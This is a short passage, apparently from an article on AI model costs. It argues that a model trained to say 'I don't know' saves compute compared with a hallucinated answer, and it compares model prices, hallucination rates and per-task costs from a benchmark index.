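Still, a model trained to abstain doesn't have to answer twice, and "I don't know" costs less to generate than a made-up paragraph. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra and has a slightly lower hallucination rate. But some customers accept high computing costs for better results. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes for each task in the Intelligence Index. At those prices, a second answer to a short factual question would add very little to the total cost.
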